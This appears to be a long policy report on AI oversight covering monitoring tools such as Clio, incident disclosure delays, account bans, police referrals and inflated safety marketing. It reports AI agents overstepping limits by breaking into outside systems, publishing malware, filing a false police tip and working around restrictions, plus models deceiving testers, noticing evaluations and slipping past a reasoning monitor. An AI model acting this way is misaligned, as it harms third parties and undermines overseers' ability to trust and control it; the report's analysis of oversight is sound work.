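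There is a reasonable case for letting a government test models early. It may know about threats from classified information that a company lacks, and 30 days' notice would give it time to protect important systems before attackers get the same tools. It might also need to act quickly if a danger appears only after release. Publishing every test result could help attackers.

But the government has withheld much more than test results. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell what would lead officials to restrict a model, or whether they treat all developers alike. Equal treatment is especially important for Anthropic, which was suing one part of the government when another ordered its models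 off the market. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit and the order were connected, but outsiders could check if the government published its criteria and briefly explained each order once the danger had passed.

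## Usage monitoring and incident reports

Officials can act on a dangerous model after its release only if someone tells them about the danger. Often only employees of the company that holds the logs can do so. Companies monitor their traffic with software and human reviewers and publish a small part of what they find.

### From the log to a human reviewer

To monitor usage, a provider logs each prompt and response with the account that sent the prompt. Its contracts determine how long it keeps these logs. For example, it might keep a tenant's question for up to 30 days or not store it at all.

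Some classifiers check for misuse while the model is answering and can block the reply, while others scan stored conversations later. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss misuse that is visible only across many accounts. People send millions of messages a day, too many for staff to read, so finding this kind of misuse requires software that summarises conversations and groups similar ones.

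Human reviewers mostly read conversations that software has already flagged, and decide whether to dismiss the flag, investigate further or penalize the account. Specialist investigators handle the most serious cases and may share what they learn with the authorities or other companies.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic has described its system for grouping conversations, called Clio, in unusual detail. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out a process that amounts to five steps:

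1. A model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each topic description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and sorts the lists into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and summary for each of the others, again without private details.
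4. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the remaining clusters, often thousands of them, into broader categories that staff can explore on a map.

If the tenant had asked about the eviction notice on claude.ai, Clio might have recorded the topic as "advice on an eviction notice" and put the conversation in a cluster about housing disputes. An analyst would see the cluster's title, summary and size, but not the tenant's name or the landlord's address.

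To test Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final clusters. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, so computing cost is a poor reason not to study usage.

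Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in Clio's privacy protection. Because Clio produces free text, they couldn't offer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person. Clio relies instead on several imperfect layers of protection, most of which depend on a model following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from Clio's summaries despite those layers.

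When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. Authorised staff can then trace a cluster to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found that many accounts were being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban the users in a cluster, because some may be innocent.

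Clio also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's other classifiers. They often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in a cluster of requests for extremely sexual and violent novels. Companies rarely publish such figures about real traffic. The figures aren't true error rates, though, because some of the conversations may have been acceptable and the standard for comparison was another model's judgment.

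Anthropic used Clio to watch for unexpected problems before the 2024 US elections and after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer. It has since used the same method in its Economic Index, which studies the work people do with Claude, and in research on people who turn to Claude for emotional support.

### Traffic that monitoring misses

Developers can't monitor how people use open weights after downloading them. They could still survey users or study public projects that build on the model. But Partnership on AI found that guidance on reporting the effects of open models is hard to put into practice, which reduces reporting.

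Monitoring is also limited for customers with zero-retention contracts. A real-time classifier can still block their requests, but no records are kept for Clio to compare later. Anthropic reserves these contracts for organisations it trusts, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Logs would have linked the attacks to the company's account, but if the company had a zero-retention contract, there might have been no logs to examine.

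Resale through cloud companies leaves a larger gap. In 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on consumer conversations and, for safety investigations, on some API traffic it served directly. It doesn't receive the content of conversations on Amazon Bedrock, so it can't use Clio to look for coordinated abuse there. An attacker who spreads a campaign across several developers' models would be even harder to spot, because each developer would see only part of it.

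Clio is also poorly suited to detecting rare events. It finds patterns across many conversations, so one person's attempt to build a weapon would probably not form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. The same caution applies to any company that reports finding no misuse of a particular kind.

### What companies publish

Usage studies describe ordinary behaviour. In Clio's sample of a million consumer conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Such studies help economists and teachers, but readers can learn little about harm from a broad breakdown of tasks, because a coding request could come from a student or a thief.

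Threat reports describe specific cases of misuse in detail, but not necessarily typical ones. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for the report, and says they don't represent typical misuse.

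The report also finds no misuse of the Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. This is mildly reassuring, but Fable 5 was released only in June 2026, so the finding covers less than three months of its use.

Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that companies should report on a predictable schedule and use the same methods and categories each time. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and the next one came ten months later. Because the gaps vary, a reader can't tell whether fraud is rising simply by counting the cases in each report.

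Totals are somewhat more useful. Anthropic's separate analysis of cyberattacks drew on 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic therefore found at least 832 offending accounts, but some offenders may have had several accounts and others may have escaped notice.

OpenAI came closer to measuring how common a problem is. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these numbers.

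### From a percentage to a rate of harm

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first percentage represents about 1.2 million people in a week (800 million × 0.0015) and the second about 560,000. Some people may be in both groups, so the two numbers can't simply be added. At this scale, a company shouldn't dismiss a problem because it affects only a fraction of a percent of users.

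They still aren't rates of harm. To calculate one, an outsider would need four further pieces of information.

The first is a defined denominator. The 800 million came from a separate announcement, and an outsider can't tell whether it covers the same accounts as the percentage. The unit also matters. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a third of the figure for users, even though the message figure also counts implicit signs. Neither figure is wrong, but a company that published only the message figure would appear to have a smaller problem.

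Outsiders would also need to know how often the detection software is wrong. OpenAI itself cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. Suppose the software catches 90% of users who show these signs and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. If p is the true share, then

0.0015 = 0.9p + 0.001(1 − p).

This gives a p of about 0.056%, or roughly 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. If the software never flagged anyone wrongly but missed half of the real cases, the true number would be 2.4 million. These error rates are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on them. When a problem is rare, most of the flagged cases can be false alarms even if the false alarm rate is very low.

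Identifying a trend would require repeating the same measurement at regular intervals. Readers can't tell from one week's figure whether a new model or a change to the system prompt made things better or worse. If OpenAI changed its definition or its software between two measurements, it would need to apply both versions to the same conversations to make the two measurements comparable.

The most important missing fact is what happened to these people. Many may have been suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have sought help because of its reply. Others may have been harmed by a reply in a conversation that contained no explicit warning sign. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio has the same limit, since it analyses conversations but can't observe what people do afterwards. Measuring outcomes would probably require volunteers for follow-up interviews, or carefully protected links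 to health records. Both would be slow and intrusive, so it's understandable that companies publish signs of distress first.

### How long incidents took to reach the public

Response times are easier to assess for incidents involving the models' own actions, because these incidents have dates. Several from 2026 have enough published detail to show how long the company took to notice, tell the people affected and inform the public. All of these arose in the companies' own training or testing rather than from customers using released products.

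In June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) traces the incident to internal training and evaluation. The model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

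Claude models entered outside systems during hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve secret information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident from the same company's exercises.

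The third case was less serious. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to make up and carry out sample tasks on random webpages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

| Incident | Event | Company detected it | Company notified those affected | Public disclosure | Time from event to notice |
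|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23 | 83 days |
| Three intrusions by Claude models | Earliest in April | July 24 | July 27, though one organisation was still out of reach on July 30 | July 30 | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Fourth intrusion by a Claude model | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | About 6 to 8 months |
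| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 | October 9 | 81 days |

The Medicare dates up to September 10 are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and texts. The date police heard about the tip comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

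For the Claude intrusions, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed them. It found the first three within two days of starting to look, told its testing partner and contacted the affected organisations three days later, and published an account three days after that. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions and might never have found out without its message.

OpenAI was much slower after detection, taking at least 29 days from its internal record of the Medicare breach to email Services Australia, which runs the portal. OpenAI was reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, so it may have had many cases to sort through, but a break-in at a national health agency should have been a high priority. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state, although this breach may not have met the state's narrow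 definition.

The agency also caused some of the delay. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A developer that breaks into a public service could avoid part of this delay by phoning the agency's security staff.

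### Looking back through old transcripts

Neither company caught the intrusions as they happened. OpenAI's July 21 announcement that its models had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring of its test logs would have helped it find the problem sooner.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missed runs, which included the fourth incident, in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group that has since questioned the strength of Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further incident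 of similar severity.

Anthropic has also added a classifier that watches its tests in real time and, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, can block a suspicious action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. This is a substantial improvement on reading transcripts months later. However, another new monitor, which examines a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the malicious software. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor judged on that basis that nobody was at risk. Companies that use AI to monitor AI therefore need to check what the model did as well as its reasoning.

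Fast disclosure is less accurate. In July, Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and reported that one model had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it added that the same model had deleted records. It also concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' own explanations. Publishing early and correcting the report later was still better than waiting until September, because the affected organisations could start repairs in July.

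### Why companies that report more can look worse

Most of this information exists because the companies looked for problems and disclosed them. Anthropic published a transcript of its most worrying incident so that other researchers could study it, and has begun to report on model behaviour between releases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, including some in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. The report doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders can't calculate a delay for most of these cases.

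Disclosing an incident can expose a company to legal action. OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face break-in, and California later investigated and sued the company. A company that never searched its logs would have had no incident to announce.

Suppose one developer has 100 incidents in a year, finds 40 and publishes all 40. Another has 200 but barely looks, so it finds and publishes only 10. The first appears four times as dangerous even though it had half as many incidents. It may also appear slower to report, because a developer that searches old logs will find old incidents, while incidents the second developer never finds don't count toward its reporting delay.

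Dividing incidents by the number of transcripts doesn't automatically solve this. Anthropic's first search found six runs with intrusions among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After a wider search, the total was seven among roughly 481 million, or one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000, even though Anthropic had found another intrusion, because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts that were unlikely to contain one.

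A fairer comparison would count only runs in which the model could have reached an outside system, and would include the share of known problems that the search catches. To measure that share, companies could plant artificial incidents in their logs and publish how many their monitors find. A company with 40 incidents and a 90% detection rate would then look better than one with 10 incidents and an unknown detection rate.

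## Enforcement of usage rules

When monitoring turns up a possible violation, the company has to decide whether the user broke a rule and what to do about it, such as banning the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

### From a rule to a sanction

Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how usage policies work. A developer lists the content that people may not generate and the fields in which they may not use the model. It makes the list legally binding by putting it in the terms of service or the model's licence. Social networks and cloud companies had such policies long before AI developers did, but an AI developer can also build its policy into the product by removing related material from the training data and training the model to refuse requests that break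 the rules.

Refusals are the first stage of enforcement, and system cards cover them fairly well. The later stages concern the user's account, and the public sees much less of them.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company enforces its rules for ChatGPT. After software flags a message, a trained reviewer considers it along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's past behaviour. If the reviewer finds an offence that deserves a ban, OpenAI tries to cut off access at once, which may include closing the user's other accounts. The user can appeal. OpenAI investigates further when a case suggests serious real-world harm, and it tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

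Someone has to use judgement at every step, as the table shows.

| Step | Where judgement enters | What Anthropic and OpenAI make public |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | How broadly to word it, and which customers to exempt | The general policy, but not every exemption |
| Flag | How sensitive to make the software | The kinds of tools, but not their settings |
| Review | Whether the user is joking, writing fiction or making a plan | An outline of the process |
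| Sanction | Whether to warn, suspend or ban | Worldwide bans (Anthropic); EU figures (both) |
| Appeal | Whether to admit a mistake | Worldwide appeals and reversals (Anthropic); EU figures (both) |
| Referral to police | Whether the danger is serious and close enough | Criteria in general terms; one quarterly total (OpenAI) |

The review step probably depends on staffing as much as on the wording of the policy, because even accurate flags don't help if nobody reads them in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

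### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic has published worldwide totals for four half-years. The figures below come from its current page and from editions dated February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026. The campaign No AI Lockout, which opposes account bans, reproduces the appeals figures for late 2025.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
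| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The last column is approximate, because Anthropic may decide an appeal in the half-year after the user files it.

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in early 2026. Appeals rose by about as much, so banned users were about as likely to appeal as before, but their appeals were three times as likely to succeed. The totals are consistent with either less accurate bans or reviewers who had become more willing to admit mistakes.

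If the reversals were correct, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably well below that, because people with a good case have the most reason to appeal.

Anthropic also changed how it describes the bans it counts. In August 2025, it gave violations of the usage policy as the only reason for bans. By January 2026, it also listed violations of the terms of service and of the supported regions policy. The count can therefore include both people who planned cyberattacks and people who signed up from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The description was the same in January and July 2026, so the change in wording can't by itself explain the latest jump.

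OpenAI's transparency page gives no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. It does report figures for users in the EU, because the Digital Services Act requires online services to publish data on content moderation and complaints. In these figures, one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of claude.ai.

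Google, Meta and xAI scored lower than Anthropic on enforcement in the Transparency Index by Wan and colleagues, though the companies may have published more since then.

Anthropic filed 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material with the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI filed more than eight times as many. The gap may reflect differences in users, effort, and how reports are counted, since OpenAI says several reports can concern the same person or image.

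These reports are much easier to standardise than reports of threats. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploads against databases of known images. This leaves little room for interpretation, whereas a reviewer who reads a violent message has to guess what its author will do.

### Two companies with the same number of bans

Suppose two companies each ban 1,000 accounts in a year. Company A has 1,200 abusive accounts and Company B has 8,000, though neither company knows this.

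| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 1,200 | 8,000 |
| **Accounts banned** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Abusive accounts among those banned | 960 | 800 |
| Innocent accounts among those banned | 40 | 200 |
| Abusive accounts missed | 240 | 7,200 |
| **Bans reversed on appeal** | **40** | **20** |

Company A catches 80% of its abusive accounts, while Company B catches 10%. Company B also bans five times as many innocent users, and its appeal form is hard to find, so only 20 of them get their accounts back. If the companies publish only the rows in bold, Company B looks slightly better.

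The number of abusive accounts each company failed to ban is missing. It can't be worked out from counts of bans and appeals, because accounts that were never banned appear in neither. A company would have to estimate it separately, for example by closely examining a random sample of the accounts it hadn't banned.

Ban counts are also hard to interpret because banned users can return with new accounts. Company A's 960 abusive accounts could belong to 30 people who each opened 32. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans could therefore reflect more misuse, better detection, or a few operators who open accounts in bulk.

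### The comparison with social media

Social media companies have dealt with this problem for longer than AI companies. In 2018, Facebook began to publish estimates of prevalence, the share of all views on the site that went to content breaking a particular rule. Reviewers checked a random sample of what people had viewed, including posts that nobody had reported. The estimate therefore included violations that Facebook had failed to remove, which a count of removals leaves out.

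Some of this applies easily to chatbots. The EU's standard template sorts a company's actions by type of violation, method of detection and type of restriction, and also covers complaints. A chatbot company can publish all of that worldwide without revealing anyone's conversations. Anthropic says the template's format isn't always suitable for a service like Claude, but that is a better reason to adapt the template than to publish less.

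Prevalence is harder to adapt to chatbots. A social media post may reach a million people, so it makes sense to weight violations by views. A chatbot's answer usually reaches one person, so the company would have to count conversations or users instead. People had also chosen to share most of the posts in Facebook's sample with others. Drawing a random sample of chats would mean examining the private conversations of people who aren't suspected of anything. Software that summarises conversations without names would reduce the intrusion but add its own errors.

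Outsiders can't help much with enforcement. Anyone who sees a threat on a social network can report it, but the intended victims of an attack planned with a chatbot never see the conversation, so the company is often the only one that could report the plan. Deleting a post also stops it from spreading, whereas banning a chatbot user doesn't take back the answers that person has already read.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

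On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old attacked people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Eight people died, including five children aged 11 to 13, and 27 others were injured, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. CP24 (2026) reports that OpenAI had investigated the account over signs of possible violent intentions. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explains in a letter to Canada's AI minister that software detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who decided whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account because the reviewers found a violation, but it didn't contact the police until after the attack because they found no "credible and imminent planning".

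The decision was apparently controversial inside the company. Fortune (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* adds that some wanted to call Canadian police but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that represents plaintiffs, so it has an interest in presenting the decision that way.

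OpenAI's software flagged the account, and a reviewer read the flag, but OpenAI did not refer the account to the police because it did not meet the threshold for referral. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account today.

She also writes that OpenAI brought in outside experts to help refine the criteria "several months" earlier, which means the work began before the attack. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Rechecking the most serious old cases whenever the threshold changes would be a fairly easy precaution, provided the company still has the conversations.

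The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT, though it would have counted as a success in enforcement statistics. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it learned of a second account only after the attacker's name became public.

In the letter, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at catching returning users and periodically reassess how sensitive its detection software should be. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

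On September 21, the province sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Nobody can be sure of that, because it depends on what the police would have done with the information eight months before the attack. Lee calls the province's legal theory new and the obstacles real (2026, *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*).

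The public still can't judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). An American journalist later revealed some of the conversations, and the federal government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

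### When to tell the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say which countries were involved or how many cases led to an arrest.

The case for wider referral is that banning someone who is planning a shooting does little to stop them, and may leave the company unable to see what they are planning. The company may be the only one that knows, since people tell chatbots things they hide from their families. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves when the law could require them to report violent threats (OPB, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead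 of safety*). Eby has called for a national threshold for such reports.

A recent case from Florida illustrates both sides' concerns. In September 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers reported her, deputies arrested her, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a diary (Constantin, 2026, *'You are never truly anonymous'*). A threat followed by a new gun is about as strong a warning as a company is likely to see, but people also write in diaries about violence they never intend to commit.

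The privacy case against wider referral is that most users who express violent thoughts won't act on them, and some may be looking for help. If they expect a chatbot to report them, they may stop talking about it, and then nobody can calm them down or suggest a doctor. An unexpected police visit can also do harm. According to Edelson's article, OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* after the shooting that too many referrals could distress young people.

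Mistakes can seriously harm the person reported. In a Brazilian case that Rijo describes, OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil, where the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators got his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If that's true, they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or he was answering its questions. But if OpenAI had not reported the man and the boy had died, the company would have faced much the same criticism as it did over Tumbler Ridge.

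Referrals also avoid some of the checks that apply when the police request user data. OpenAI (2026) says it gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It reports that it received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. When the company refers a user to the police itself, its staff decide whether there is an emergency, and no judge has to approve the decision first.

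Companies' stated thresholds differ too. OpenAI refers to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Anthropic's privacy policy, which Constantin quotes, allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property, and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. The same conversation could lead to a police visit for a user of one company and only a ban for a user of the other, though the written policies don't show how often either company uses its discretion.

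Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different cases. Privacy is a strong reason not to let software report people automatically, and not to report anyone for dark moods or violent fiction. It is a weaker reason not to report someone when a trained reviewer has read the whole conversation and found a specific threat that the person seems able to carry out. The hard cases are alarming but vague, as the Tumbler Ridge account seems to have been. Companies can't set a sensible threshold for reporting those cases without knowing how earlier referrals turned out.

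A legal duty to report would at least make the threshold public and apply it to every company. But if a company faced a heavy fine for missing a threat and no penalty for reporting a harmless user, it would have a reason to report almost everything to the police, who could then miss the serious cases.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has promised data on how well its safeguards work but hasn't committed to particular figures, Rijo notes. The most useful figures would be the number of referrals in each country, the share that police considered credible, and the number of people who turned out to pose no threat. OpenAI may not have all of this, because police forces would need to report back on what they found.

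## Marketing claims and the version that was tested

OpenAI already advertises how safe its models are, but its first safety report on enforcement isn't due until 2027. Buyers are much more likely to see the advertising than a system card. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered roughly 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards and related documents. Customers need a summary of all that, and the company selling the model is usually the first to write one.

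### How a test result became a sales claim

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported how often the model did something unintended while operating a computer. The tests used realistic office software, such as email and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. The model failed if it made an unauthorised purchase, leaked data or caused another unintended outcome.

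OpenAI's system card gives results with and without a confirmation policy, which specifies when the model should stop and ask the user for approval. Without the policy, Astra failed 3.4% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 18.8%. With the policy, which users get by default, the failure rates were 3.0% and 8.0%.

The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has different figures because OpenAI used a simpler research set-up to compare Astra with other companies' models. In that set-up, Astra failed 2.4% of the time and Sol 22.0%. According to a footnote, people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, never encounter the version without confirmation.

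A week later, OpenAI published a page for business customers, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*. It claims that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both percentages follow from the launch post's figures, but the improvement is smaller with the safeguards that customers have.

| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
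| Launch post, no added safeguards (used on the sales page) | 22.0% | 2.4% | 89% |
| Launch post, with automated review | 4.3% | 1.8% | 58% |
| System card, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| System card, with confirmation policy (default for users) | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |

The confirmation policy already prevented more than half of Sol's failures, which left less for Astra to improve. A customer who switched models with the default settings could expect about five fewer failures per 100 of these difficult tasks, rather than the 20 or so that the 89% figure is based on.

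OpenAI says on its sales page that the tests used the hardest business scenarios, that its products include confirmation policies, and that extra checks improved both models. But it leaves out the failure rates and the smaller improvement under default settings. The comparison with Claude is even weaker. OpenAI ran both companies' models through a generic set-up without the protections it normally adds to its own products, and it concedes in a footnote that the two providers' safeguards and tools still differed.

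Customer testimonials can leave out even more detail. OpenAI's main product page for Astra quotes a manager at Box, a company that stores business documents, who found the model more than 10% less likely to make confidently incorrect assertions. The quotation doesn't give the comparison model, sample size or method.

### What "most aligned" leaves out

A model is aligned to the extent that it does what its developers and users intend. The launch post calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", while OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, claims only that Astra is better aligned than Sol. The post's alignment table lists six measures but gives rivals' scores on only one, the computer-use test. Those scores are for three Claude models, and the table has none for Google's Gemini.

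The Hugging Face break-in prompted one of the six measures. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in systems the model wasn't supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol attacked those systems in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The launch post gives 48% for Sol, perhaps because of a different effort setting. According to the system card, the test covers only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. On September 9, six days after launch, OpenAI expanded its warnings about the limits of its alignment tests.

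Outside testers reported less reassuring results. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In these simulations, Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects and created fake identities to deceive their developers. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in about half of its samples at maximum effort, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way.

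OpenAI published all of this in the system card, and the launch post also admits that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. The sales page mentions none of it. Transformer used the card to argue that calling Astra the world's most aligned model was irresponsible. It quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, as suspecting that OpenAI had suppressed specific bad behaviours without fixing their cause.

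There is fairly good evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but little evidence that it is better aligned than every other model. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with both Astra and Sol, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

Sam Altman called Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model ever" on television, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. On launch day, Microsoft made a similar claim, which it attributed to OpenAI, and noted that OpenAI "plans to publish" the supporting evaluations.

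Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, similarly lost its main condition. In the system card, Anthropic calls it "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", which is one in-house test. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) quotes the company as calling it "the most aligned Opus model", without mentioning the audit. The Next Web reported that it was Anthropic's most aligned model and mentioned the audit only in connection with the model's low rate of deception.

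The ranking also changed soon afterwards. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. So a customer who upgraded to the newer, more powerful model couldn't assume it was also better behaved.

A company can easily publish a claim together with its qualification. In its risk report on the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release, and in the next sentence warned that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Anthropic also noted that the model was more capable of working around restrictions than earlier models. A better-aligned model can still be more dangerous if it is also more capable, because it can do more damage when it misbehaves.

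### When the tested version isn't the one on sale

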